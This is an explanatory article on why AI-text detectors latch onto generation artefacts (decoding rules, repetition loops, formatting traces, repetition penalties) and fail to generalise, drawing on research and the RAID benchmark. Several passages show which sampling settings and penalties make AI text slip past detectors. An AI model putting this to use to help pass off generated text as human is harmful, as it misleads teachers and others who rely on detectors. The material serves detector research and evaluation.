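# Generation artefacts and the generalisation of AI-text detectors

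## What a text detector can learn, and how it is tested

A detector of AI-written text is a program that labels a piece of writing as human-written or AI-written. Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold. Teachers use them on student essays, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) lists peer review, admissions, journalism and content moderation among the other areas where a detector's output now affects people.

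AI-generated text here means text from large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one. A text's generator is the model that wrote it.

### Building a detector

A trained detector learns from two sets of text, one written by humans and one by AI. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) took one such pair from HC3, a corpus in which people and ChatGPT answered the same questions. For a second pair they used ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations by Reddit users. ELI5 has no AI answers, so they had Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answer 15,000 of its questions. They discarded the questions, since a detector in use will not have them, and matched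 each human answer with an AI answer whose word count was within 20% of its own. They then fine-tuned pretrained networks such as BERT and RoBERTa on the labelled answers. Each network scores a text between 0 and 1, and a text that scores above 0.5 is classified as AI.

Many of the choices in such a recipe have little to do with authorship. Mistral's replies had a limit of 150 tokens, and all came from one instruction template and one randomness setting. For *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took the first 20 tokens of human documents, had 13 generators continue them, and trimmed the results to about 120 tokens. In both cases, the AI texts represent one way of using particular models, and a classifier learns whatever separates those texts from the human ones.

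Researchers also have to choose a threshold. For *CrisisFake*, a dataset of 12,000 social-media posts about disasters, Zhou and Zhan (2026) chose theirs using separate posts about other disasters. They picked the value that caught the most AI posts while flagging at most 5% of the human ones, then kept it fixed.

A zero-shot detector does without the labelled examples. It runs the text through an existing language model and measures how predictable the text is. The usual measure is perplexity, whose logarithm for a text of L tokens is

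log PPL = −(1/L) · Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it).

Text from a language model tends to have low perplexity. Using the old model GPT-2 Small, Baidya and colleagues measured a median perplexity of about 11 for ChatGPT's answers in HC3 and 44 for the human ones. An odd prompt can raise the perplexity of AI text. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The result had a higher perplexity than the average human text because, without the prompt, those two words are unlikely to occur together. Their detector, Binoculars, therefore divides the log-perplexity by a baseline, the cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable one model's predictions are under a second, closely related model given the same text. The capybara passage scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so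 Binoculars labelled it "AI". How well zero-shot detectors work still depends on the conditions. When Zhou and Zhan ran Binoculars on their disaster posts with its published settings, it detected 1.8% of the AI-generated ones.

### Provenance and its traces

A text's provenance is who or what produced its words. Identical texts can have different provenances. Zhou and Zhan made several versions of each human post. In one, a model corrected the spelling and grammar and changed as little as possible, and they still counted the result as human. In another, a model wrote a new post from a list of the facts. These two versions were identical in 7% of cases, where no program that takes only the text as input can label both correctly.

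Those posts average about 15 words, and longer texts will seldom match like that. But even in a longer text, a detector has only indirect evidence. It relies on generation artefacts, which are regularities that come from how the text was produced. Whether a detector works outside the laboratory depends on which of these artefacts persist when the prompt, the model or the kind of text changes. It helps to sort them by cause.

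**Decoding.** A rule that always picks the most probable next token can make a model repeat the same sentence over and over, which people rarely do. Dugan and colleagues analysed a trained detector and found that repeated sequences were among the features it had learned. A different decoding rule can remove the repetition without changing the model.

The prompt sets a text's topic and much of its length and register (how formal the writing is). Zhou and Zhan had their AI posts rewritten to express fear, sadness, anger or hope, with the facts unchanged. The share of posts containing em dashes rose from 0.3% to 21.3%, and the average length rose from 13 words to 17. They also used a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to repair failed rewrites, so some of those dashes may come from that model rather than from the prompt.

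A chat assistant often begins its answer with a phrase such as "Certainly, here is" and breaks the content into bullet points. A researcher who collects the whole reply also collects the opening phrase, which a student would probably delete before handing in the answer. The detector that Dugan and colleagues examined had features for the phrase "AI language model" and for the symbols that mark headings and lists in chat output.

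Human text also picks up marks when it is collected. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) looked at scientific abstracts from a 2024 detection contest. The organisers had copied the human abstracts with the line breaks and spacing of their source, and every one contained a double space. Only 2% of the AI abstracts did, because they came from the model as clean blocks. Searching for a double space sorts this dataset with 99% accuracy. Cleaning, which means removing obvious signs of origin, can leave marks too. Zhou and Zhan deleted user names that a model had invented, which left a stranded "RT" in 10.8% of their AI posts and in none of the human ones.

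**Model style.** Models also use certain words and constructions especially often. Many of these habits come from post-training, the training on instructions and preferences that turns a raw model into an assistant. *SV-Detect* (2026) tested a simple classifier that used only cues a person could list by hand, such as em dashes, markdown, "Moreover" and "showcase". It ranked an AI text above a human one 76 to 82% of the time on one benchmark and 88 to 91% on another. In two other collections of abstracts, Voznyuk and Grabovoy found a gap in average word length that no reformatting could remove. They treat this gap as a legitimate signal and the line breaks as a spurious one. That seems right, though the next model may have a different style.

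A shortcut is a feature that separates the two classes in the training data but not under other conditions. The double space is a clear example, and traces of the other kinds can become shortcuts too. Finding a shortcut in a dataset does not prove that any detector uses it, so Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested detectors by giving AI abstracts the line breaks and spacing of the human ones, without changing a word. For a public detector trained on HC3, this flipped 42 to 58% of the correct "AI" labels, beyond those flipped by a comparable reformatting in the AI pattern. These percentages cover only the AI abstracts the detector had originally caught, which were fewer than half. The scores of RADAR, which was trained against a paraphrasing model, did not change on average.

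### Measuring the errors

Two rates describe what a detector does at a given threshold. Recall is the share of AI texts that it labels AI, and the false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it labels AI. If a high score means AI, lowering the threshold never lowers either rate, so neither is very informative alone. One setup in *CrisisFake*, which asked a chat model who had written each post, reached a recall of 99.7% at one threshold but also labelled 99.8% of the human posts AI.

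Hans and colleagues argue that the false-positive rate should come first, because the worst harm falls on people whose own writing is labelled as AI-generated. They report that at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000, their detector, Binoculars, caught over 90% of ChatGPT's text on several kinds of document. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) cites a test of 13 detectors in which false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Rates vary partly because human scores scatter more widely on short texts, so a threshold that is safe for long passages can produce many more false alarms on short ones.

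AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random AI text gets a higher AI score than a random human text, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It is useful for checking whether a score holds any information, but it does not reliably predict what will happen to actual users. Baidya and colleagues trained a network called DeBERTa on HC3 and tested it on ELI5, where its AUROC was 0.876 but its accuracy was 57%. The network mostly scored AI texts higher than human texts, but the threshold of 0.5 was too low to separate them, because AI texts averaged close to 1 and human texts averaged 0.85.

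A summary score can obscure a high false-positive rate. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 30 linguistic features and got an F1 of 80 out of 100 on the matching test set (F1 combines recall with the share of "AI" labels that are correct). The detector wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts, a false-positive rate of 74%. The most influential feature was the number of paragraphs. Human texts that the detector passed had a median of 17 paragraphs, while those it flagged had a median of one.

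### Training conditions and new ones

Researchers usually hold back part of their data and test the detector on that. The held-back texts come from the same prompts, models and sources as the training texts, so a shortcut learned in training works on them just as well. To test whether the detector generalises, researchers have to change the conditions. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) separates three such changes: a new prompt with the same model and dataset, a new model, or a new dataset.

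Suppose a researcher has 1,000 AI texts and 1,000 human texts. One stock opening appears in 90% of the AI texts and 2% of the human ones, and the detector labels a text AI if it has that opening and human otherwise. With a different prompt, only 15% of the new AI texts begin that way, so the detector identifies 15% of them, down from 90%.

| | Training prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| AI texts labelled AI | 900 of 1,000 | 150 of 1,000 |
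| Human texts labelled AI | 20 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| Recall | 90% | 15% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 2% |
| Accuracy | 94% | 56.5% |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.565 |

A model wrote all the AI texts in both columns. The false-positive rate is also the same in both, so a university that monitors only wrongful accusations would not notice a change. Unlike in the DeBERTa case, a better threshold would not help, because most of the new AI texts lack the one feature the detector responds to.

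Real detectors use many features at once and tend to fail less completely. The fine-tuned network in Dugan and colleagues' study had an AUROC of 0.998 on held-back data and 0.856 on a separate test set with a different mix of texts. At a false-positive rate of 5%, its recall fell from 99% to 53%. Pu and colleagues' detectors averaged 94 to 96% accuracy on the generator they were trained on, but none worked on all 13 generators. A detector trained on a mixture without GPT-3 or GPT-4 scored 43% on news text from GPT-4, which is worse than chance. With GPT-3 in the mixture but still no GPT-4, accuracy on GPT-4 was about 85%. Some traces evidently carry over between related models, which Pu and colleagues take as a sign that different generators leave similar artefacts.

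The training data can also affect which models are hard to detect. Pudasaini and colleagues tested two of their detectors on models newer than either training set. The first missed 23% of the texts from GPT-5.2 and under 1% of those from Gemini 3 Pro. The second, a different type of classifier trained on different data, missed 3% of the GPT-5.2 texts and 18% of the Gemini 3 Pro texts.

A drop in score is still weak evidence of a shortcut, since the new test may be harder. One detector in Pudasaini and colleagues' study fell from an F1 of 97 on the dataset it was trained on to 67 on another. But detectors trained on that second dataset reached only about 80 on it, so much of the drop probably comes from harder texts.

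Removing the suspected traces and leaving the rest alone is a more informative test. Zhou and Zhan did this with a detector trained on disaster posts. It had an AUROC of 0.733 at distinguishing the original human posts from the factual AI ones. A classifier that used only seven surface features, such as length, hashtags and the stranded "RT", scored 0.784. They then stripped most of these marks from all the posts and retrained the detector. Its AUROC fell to 0.594, which removed about 60% of its margin over guessing. The remaining margin could come from the model's style or from another shortcut that nobody has thought to remove.

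## GPT-2 text: repetition and sampling as the signal

Decoding is the easiest source of artefacts to study on its own, because a researcher can change the decoding rule while keeping the model, prompt and topic the same. Much of the early work did this with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in four sizes during 2019. GPT-2 continues text and was not trained as a chat assistant, so its output lacks the stock phrases of later chatbots. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe how OpenAI also published a collection of GPT-2's outputs to help others train detectors. Some of those detectors were very accurate on text like their training data, but much of what they had learned to detect was the effect of the decoding rule.

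### From probabilities to text

Suppose a model is given the prompt "The whales were stranded on the" and only five tokens can come next. The table gives the model's probability for each token and the chance of picking it under each of four decoding rules.

| Next token | Model's probability | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beach | 45% | 100% | 63% | 60% | 50% |
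| shore | 30% | 0 | 28% | 40% | 33% |
| coast | 15% | 0 | 7% | 0 | 17% |
| sand | 6% | 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| moon | 4% | 0 | 0.5% | 0 | 0 |

The simplest approach, pure sampling, draws each token at random using the model's own probabilities. It picks "moon" once in 25 tries. At a 4% error rate, a 200-token passage would contain about eight bad tokens, and each would become part of the context for later draws. Most of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens are very unlikely at any given step, but their combined probability is substantial. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, call these unlikely tokens the "unreliable tail". When they used pure sampling to have GPT-2 continue a news story about stranded whales, it produced the made-up word "umidauda", apparently a kind of bird.

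Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so the same prompt always produces the same text. Beam search keeps several partial continuations at once and returns the one with the highest overall probability.

Temperature changes how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. For a temperature T, the new probability of token i is

p_T(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T), with the sum over all tokens j.

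At T = 0.5 this means squaring each probability and rescaling. The five squares add up to 0.3202, and the square for "beach" is 0.2025, so its new probability is 0.2025/0.3202, or 63%. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and a temperature close to 0 gives almost the same result as greedy decoding. Temperature never rules a token out completely, and even at T = 0.5 "moon" has a 0.5% chance.

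Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With k = 2, only "beach" and "shore" remain, and "beach" gets 45/75, or 60%. Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, it keeps "beach", "shore" and "coast", because the first two add up to only 75% and "coast" brings the total to 90%.

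Holtzman and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling because no fixed k in top-k sampling suits every context. After "the United States of", a model might give "America" a probability of 97%. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 then keeps only "America", while top-k with k = 2 also keeps the runner-up, however odd. After "She bought a", hundreds of nouns would be fine, but k = 40 excludes most of them.

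### Why likely text loops

Holtzman and colleagues tested whether the most probable text is also the best. They had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages under different decoding rules, generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens for each rule. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended in a phrase of two or more tokens that occurred at least three times in a row. They also measured perplexity, using GPT-2 itself.

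| Text | Passages ending in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Beam search, 16 continuations | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.5 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.9 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.1 |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 22.7 |

All the AI rows come from the same model, but a detector that looked for repetition loops would catch most of the passages generated with greedy decoding and almost none of those generated with nucleus sampling.

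The perplexities show that people do not write the most probable text. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so their writing keeps moving to less predictable words. This is a conjecture, and it explains the blandness of greedily decoded text better than its repetition.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, studied the loops directly. They repeated a sentence such as "I love oranges" and measured the probability of "oranges" after the next "I love". Their model had 750 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 Large, and was trained on Wikipedia articles. They tested 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

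A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. More copies raised it further, up to a ceiling, and this happened even with the random strings. The probability rose fastest for sentences with a high initial probability.

Greedy decoding tends to produce that kind of sentence. Once the sentence is in the context, a second copy becomes more probable. If that copy becomes the most probable continuation, greedy decoding selects it, which makes a third copy even more probable. In the Wikipedia articles that Xu and colleagues used, only 0.02% of sentences repeated the previous one.

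Pure sampling can break out of a repetition loop. Suppose every token of a repeated 20-token sentence has a 95% chance of continuing the loop. Pure sampling then completes another copy with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the loop will probably end soon. Greedy decoding completes it every time, and so does nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, because a token with 95% probability fills the nucleus by itself and leaves no other token to sample.

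Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, proved that for any p above one half, nucleus sampling cannot leave a loop at a given token if and only if the loop's next token has a probability of at least p. They then repeated sentences and other snippets up to 200 times in the context of eleven open models. By the end, between 71% and 100% of the snippets had no exit under nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, depending on the model, while pure sampling always left one. So nucleus sampling seems to have prevented loops in GPT-2 mainly by making them unlikely to start.

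A low temperature can have much the same effect without removing any tokens. Chen and Wang asked the small model Qwen3-4B for 360 pieces of structured output, such as tables and logs. With its recommended settings, 59 looped until they reached the length limit. At the same temperature of 0.6 but without truncation, 53 did, and 24 did at a temperature of 1.

One possible cause of repetition inside the model is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current tokens and raises the probability of whatever came next. This is useful when a name recurs in an article, but it also favours copying whole sentences. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also describes "repetition neurons". Those in the middle layers tend to detect a repeating pattern, and those in the top layers drive the copying, often by amplifying the signal from induction heads.

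Repetition may have more than one mechanism. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave an open Pythia model the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human sentences, and 82% of the greedy continuations fell into repetition. They then produced the same loops artificially by showing the model each repeated sequence twice. In the natural loops, the model was confident from the start, and most of its attention heads (the components that draw on earlier tokens) promoted repetition to some degree. In the artificial loops, its confidence started low, and a few heads counteracted the repetition. The outputs were identical, so the text alone would not show which process had produced it.

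### Loops in current models

Newer models still loop, although mostly in particular kinds of text. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked the smallest model in Google's open Gemma 4 family to list the 88 constellations, using ordinary sampling settings, and seven of eight attempts looped. In one list, the first 47 entries were mostly right and all the others were "Volans". Reversing the effect of a single neuron stopped the loops on the prompts the researchers had used to find it. The larger models needed different edits, in one case to more than 1,000 neurons, so a single "loop circuit" common to all models is unlikely. On new prompts and random seeds, the edits reduced the loops across four models from 46 to 12 in 384 attempts.

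Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are also prone to repetition. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several open models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if it repeated any sequence of 30 words or tokens at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30% of its responses. Its teacher, the larger model whose answers it had learned from, was QwQ-32B, which looped in 4%. A perfect copy would loop no more than its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the problem to errors in learning. Raising the temperature largely removed the loops, but the small model's answers remained much longer than its teacher's.

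Hosted models can also produce repetitive text. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 because lower values may cause looping, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning.

Looping is less common in prose than in structured text. At the default settings in Chen and Wang's tests, Qwen3-4B looped on none of the prose prompts and 21% of the structured ones, while Llama-3.1-8B looped on 7% and 16%. Beam search has also become rare in chat systems, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). A repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once the model has used them, can suppress many of the remaining loops. A detector would therefore rarely find loops in AI-written essays.

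### Missing rare words

Truncation prevents most of the gibberish of pure sampling, but it also skews word frequencies. In the whale example, top-k sampling never writes "coast" and writes "beach" 60% of the time instead of 45%. "Beach" reads naturally in the sentence, so the excess is visible only over many such choices, and a classifier trained on thousands of texts can detect it.

Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, measured this trace in GPT-2 Large under pure sampling, top-k sampling with k = 40, and nucleus sampling with p = 0.96. Under top-k, the 500 most common first tokens accounted for about 80% of the passages generated. In human text and under the other two methods, it took at least 1,100 tokens to cover the same share.

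A simple classifier that used only word counts reached 79% accuracy on top-k text, compared with 60% on nucleus sampling and 59% on pure sampling. Guessing would give 50%. Solaiman and colleagues found a similar gap for the largest GPT-2 model. Their classifier, which counted words and pairs of words, reached 93% on top-k text and 74% on pure sampling.

Ippolito and colleagues mainly used fine-tuned BERT networks as detectors. For each sampling method, they generated 250,000 passages and paired them with 250,000 excerpts from web pages, then removed any text shorter than 192 tokens. The human excerpts came from the same kind of pages GPT-2 was trained on, which made it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising the source. The researchers cut the remaining texts to ten lengths, from 2 to 192 tokens. They also made two versions of each dataset, one where GPT-2 started with no text and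 one where it started with a single token of human text. They trained a separate detector for each combination of sampling method, length and starting condition.

Longer texts were easier to detect. When GPT-2 generated text without a prompt, detection accuracy on nucleus and pure sampling rose from about 55% for the shortest fragments to about 81% at 192 tokens. On top-k sampling, accuracy was already above 80% at 16 tokens.

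The detector reached about 90% accuracy on top-k text only two tokens long. Without a prompt, GPT-2 assigns the same probabilities to the first token every time, so top-k text always begins with one of the same 40 tokens. When the researchers took the first token from a human-written page instead, accuracy at that length fell to about 65%, so most of the detector's advantage over guessing had come from the absence of a prompt.

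People had nearly the opposite difficulty. Ippolito and colleagues first tried paid online workers, who scored about 50%, then recruited university students and went through ten examples with them. The students were right 71% of the time on 192-token passages. Their accuracy was lowest on top-k text (64%) and highest on nucleus text (77%), though the exact figures are uncertain because there were only 50 AI passages per sampling method. A plausible explanation is that readers notice contradictions and nonsense, which top-k reduces by excluding unlikely words, while the detector responds to that exclusion.

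### The same model with another setting

If the detectors had learned general features of GPT-2's writing, changing the sampling method should have made little difference. Ippolito and colleagues tested each detector on all three kinds of text, using 192-token passages.

| Training text | Accuracy on top-k | Accuracy on nucleus | Accuracy on pure sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 90.1% | 57.1% | 43.8% |
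| Nucleus | 79.1% | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| Pure sampling | 47.8% | 63.7% | 81.7% |
| Equal mixture | 88.7% | 74.2% | 72.2% |

The detector trained on top-k text was 43.8% accurate on pure sampling, which is worse than chance. About half of the test texts were human, so it flagged human texts more often than AI ones. This may be because top-k text is more predictable than human text, while pure sampling is less predictable, as Holtzman and colleagues found when they measured perplexity. A detector that has learned to treat a shortage of unlikely words as a sign of AI would flag human writing more often than pure sampling. The detector trained on pure sampling also failed on top-k text, with an accuracy of 47.8%.

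Nucleus sampling with p = 0.96 lies between the two, and the detector trained on it did reasonably well on everything. Training on a mixture also helped, but the mixed detector was 7 percentage points less accurate on nucleus text than the specialised one, and more than 9 points less accurate on pure sampling.

OpenAI's detector showed the same weakness more strongly. Solaiman and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and reached about 95% accuracy on text from the largest GPT-2. They trained a version of the detector on each combination of four model sizes and three sampling methods, then tested every version on all twelve combinations. Each test used 5,000 human texts and 5,000 GPT-2 texts, all 510 tokens long.

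The version of the detector trained on top-k text from the largest model was 99.1% accurate on more text of that kind, but only 50.2% accurate on pure sampling from the same model. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, 99.1% accuracy means the detector caught at least 98% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged at most 1.8% of the human texts. If the human texts were the same in both tests, 50.2% accuracy means it caught at most about 2% of the AI texts produced by pure sampling.

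The tests used the same GPT-2 model with the same weights, and differed only in a sampling setting that anyone running the model could easily change. The detector had learned to recognise the setting k = 40. As long as everyone used that setting, recognising it would have looked the same as recognising GPT-2.

The version trained on nucleus text did much better, scoring 94 to 97% across all model sizes and sampling methods. Its training data is a likely reason. Solaiman and colleagues had drawn p at random between 0.8 and 1.0, so the data ranged from strongly truncated text to nearly pure sampling. No single degree of truncation marked all the AI texts, so the detector had to rely on something else.

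How easily a user can change the setting now depends on the model. People who run open models on their own computers can choose any decoding rule. But two of Google's hosted models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignore the sampling values that developers send, according to a blog post by Schmalbach, a software developer, who cites Google's migration guide. A student could not avoid a detector by adjusting the temperature of such a model. Google could still change the setting for everyone at once, and a detector's developers might find out only when its accuracy dropped.

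GPT-2 is now mainly of historical interest, but the problem persists. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) used Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, with 37 decoding settings. They started with 2,000 human texts and matching prompts, and generated one AI counterpart for each text under every setting.

Word variety again depended on the sampling setting. One of their measures is the average number of words before the share of distinct words in a stretch of text falls below 72%. This average was 95 words for human text, 28 at a temperature of 0.5, and 70 for nucleus sampling with p = 0.9. At a temperature of 1.3 it exceeded 15,000, because the output was nonsense that hardly repeated a word.

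RoBERTa detectors trained on nucleus text averaged 93% on nucleus text and 61% on text from temperatures above 1. The low score at high temperatures matters less than it seems, since a reader would notice that the text is nonsense. Detectors trained on pure sampling did well almost everywhere, averaging between 87% and 99%, unlike their GPT-2 counterparts. The settings that transfer well can therefore differ between models.

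Zero-shot detectors are also sensitive to decoding, even though they have no training examples to overfit. Dubois and colleagues tested Binoculars, which corrects perplexity for how predictable the context is, and gave it the advantage of scoring with Llama-3.2-3B, the same model that generated the text. Its AUROC was 0.99 for top-k text with k = 10 and 0.64 with k = 1,000, where the variety of words was close to that of human text. At a temperature of 1.1 it was 0.02, so the detector almost always scored an AI text as more human-like than a human one.

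Training the detectors on a mixture of all the settings solved most of the problem, with accuracy of at least 95% on every setting. Dubois and colleagues then kept the AI texts in the test but replaced the human ones, which were BBC news articles, with news articles from another collection. Average accuracy fell to 72%. The detector could now handle changes in decoding, but it had also learned features specific to the human texts it was trained on.

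## The RAID benchmark: detection with and without a repetition penalty

The GPT-2 experiments showed that a detector can depend heavily on how a model picks its words. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a much larger scale. RAID is a benchmark, a shared collection of texts for comparing detectors. It contains text from the same generators, domains and prompts under greedy decoding and pure sampling, each with and without a repetition penalty. The penalty suppresses repetition loops, so a detector that relies on them should do worse on penalised text. But the penalty also changes the text in other ways that make some detectors fail.

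### The texts and prompts

RAID starts from 14,971 human documents in eight domains: scientific abstracts, book plot summaries, BBC news articles, poems, recipes, Reddit posts, film reviews and Wikipedia introductions. Eleven models then wrote counterparts to each document from its title alone. They were GPT-2, GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Cohere's Command model, Llama 2 70B Chat, and both the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B and MPT-30B. A base model, like GPT-2, only continues text.

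The six open models ran under all four decoding settings. The five hosted models did not offer this kind of penalty, so they ran only under greedy decoding and pure sampling. That makes 34 AI texts for each human document, or 509,014 in total.

Chat models received an instruction, such as to write the body of a BBC news article with a given title without repeating the title. Base models received text to continue, such as "The following is the full text of a news article titled [title] from bbc ...".

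Dugan and colleagues developed these templates over two rounds of review. They read ten outputs per model in each domain, looking for loops, comments about the task and other signs of machine-written text. When they found problems, they rewrote the prompts and restarted the review. Naming a website in the prompt improved the base models' output, and telling chat models not to repeat the title improved theirs. Some loops and comments remained.

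The prompts set no length or style because the researchers wanted to imitate ordinary use. As a result, GPT-3's texts average 186 tokens and MPT Chat's 219, compared with 379 for the human documents, so length alone gives a detector some information.

### How the penalty works

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced the repetition penalty in *CTRL* to get the accuracy of greedy decoding without its repetitive loops. A good model gives "Canberra" the highest probability when asked for the capital of Australia, but sampling will sometimes pick Melbourne or Sydney. They therefore proposed decoding greedily, or nearly so, while making tokens that have already appeared less likely to be chosen again.

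A model first gives every token a score x, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the penalised version is

p(i) = exp(x_i / θ_i) / Σ exp(x_j / θ_j), with the sum over all tokens j,

where θ_i equals a constant θ if token i has already appeared and 1 if it has not. Keskar and colleagues found that a θ of about 1.2 worked well, and RAID uses 1.2.

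Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 3 and 2, and the text already contains the first. Without the penalty, the first token has a probability of e³/(e³ + e²), or 73%. Dividing its score by 1.2 gives 2.5, which lowers the probability to 62%.

Dividing a negative score by θ raises it instead of lowering it, since −3 divided by 1.2 is −2.5. Current software therefore multiplies negative scores by θ, according to *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (Hollows, 2026). Even with this fix, adding the same number to every score changes the effect of the penalty, although it leaves the original probabilities unchanged. With scores of 13 and 12, the used token again starts at 73%, but the penalty now lowers it to 24%.

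Hollows found that the share of used tokens with a positive score ranged from 17% in GPT-2 to 95% in a Qwen coding model. The same θ of 1.2 therefore probably affected some of RAID's generators more strongly than others.

The penalty also applies to every token already used, including "the" and the full stop, whether or not the model is looping. The damage is clearest in formats that require repetition. Hollows had the Qwen model write JSON, a data format full of recurring brackets and quotation marks. With θ at 1.3, the share of valid outputs fell from 97% to 23%. Prose can lose a repeated word with less harm, but the model still has to find alternatives to words it would normally reuse.

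### Less repetition than people

Dugan and colleagues measured repetitiveness with Self-BLEU, which rises when the same word sequences recur. Human text scored 7.6. Averaged over the decoding settings, the base models scored far higher (23.9 for GPT-2, 22.1 for MPT and 19.1 for Mistral). Most chat models scored close to the human level, including GPT-4 (9.4) and Mistral Chat (9.2), and MPT Chat scored below it (5.4). Sampling and the repetition penalty each greatly reduced repetition.

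Sampling with a repetition penalty can push word variety and perplexity far above human levels. Dubois and colleagues tested six penalty strengths, using human texts and prompts from RAID. On their measure of word variety, human text scored 95 and pure sampling from Llama-3.2-3B scored 121. A mild penalty of 1.05 raised the model's score to 428, and a penalty of 1.2 raised it to 4,374. Mean perplexity was 14 for human text, 38 for pure sampling, 108 with the 1.05 penalty and 547 with the 1.2 penalty. The stronger penalties often produced nonsense.

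### Results by decoding setting

Dugan and colleagues ran twelve detectors on RAID without retraining them. For each detector and domain, they chose the threshold that flagged 5% of the human texts, although ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, could not get down to 5% in some domains. This calibration favours the detectors, because a real user may have no human texts from the relevant domain to calibrate on.

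The table shows the recall of seven detectors on text from open models. Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR are zero-shot, RADAR and OpenAI's GPT-2 detector are trained, and GPTZero and Originality are commercial.

| Detector | Base, greedy | Base, greedy + penalty | Base, sampled | Base, sampled + penalty | Chat, sampled | Chat, sampled + penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 99.9% | 62.3% | 72.4% | 0.6% | 99.7% | 60.6% |
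| Fast-DetectGPT | 97.8% | 56.1% | 79.7% | 0.6% | 96.2% | 40.5% |
| GLTR | 99.6% | 56.9% | 44.5% | 0.5% | 83.9% | 38.3% |
| RADAR | 91.8% | 63.8% | 48.3% | 31.8% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector (large) | 98.5% | 43.0% | 67.2% | 53.4% | 71.4% | 19.5% |
| GPTZero | 74.7% | 34.6% | 9.4% | 4.8% | 98.4% | 82.5% |
| Originality | 99.9% | 64.1% | 89.0% | 51.2% | 97.7% | 72.5% |

The repetition penalty lowered recall in every comparison. On text from base models with greedy decoding, recall fell most for OpenAI's detector, by about 55 percentage points. The detector may have learned to recognise repetition, but the comparison can't confirm this because the penalty changes too many other features of the text.

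On text sampled from base models with a repetition penalty, the three zero-shot detectors flagged less than 1% as AI, whereas random guessing would flag 5% at this threshold. They were therefore more likely to label a human text as AI than one of these AI texts.

The two-token example shows why. A zero-shot detector scores the text with a model that applies no penalty. When the generator samples with the penalty, it picks the unused token 38% of the time instead of 27%, and the detector's model assigns that token a low probability. The average of −log p, the quantity behind perplexity, therefore rises from 0.58 to 0.69. A real vocabulary has thousands of unlikely tokens that can gain probability this way. In the example, the penalty wouldn't change the output of greedy decoding, which would still pick the used token because 2.5 is greater than 2. This probably explains why the zero-shot detectors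 did so much better on penalised greedy text.

Binoculars corrects for unpredictable text, but it still failed to detect text generated with a repetition penalty. In Dubois and colleagues' tests, its AUROC was 0.07 at a penalty of 1.05 and 0.016 at 1.2. They found that it did worst on text where its two language models made very different predictions, which pushes its score towards "human".

The repetition penalty left an artefact, an excess of variety, that led Binoculars to classify the penalised texts as human. Dubois and colleagues point out that these texts consistently scored higher than human ones, so a second threshold for suspiciously high scores would catch them.

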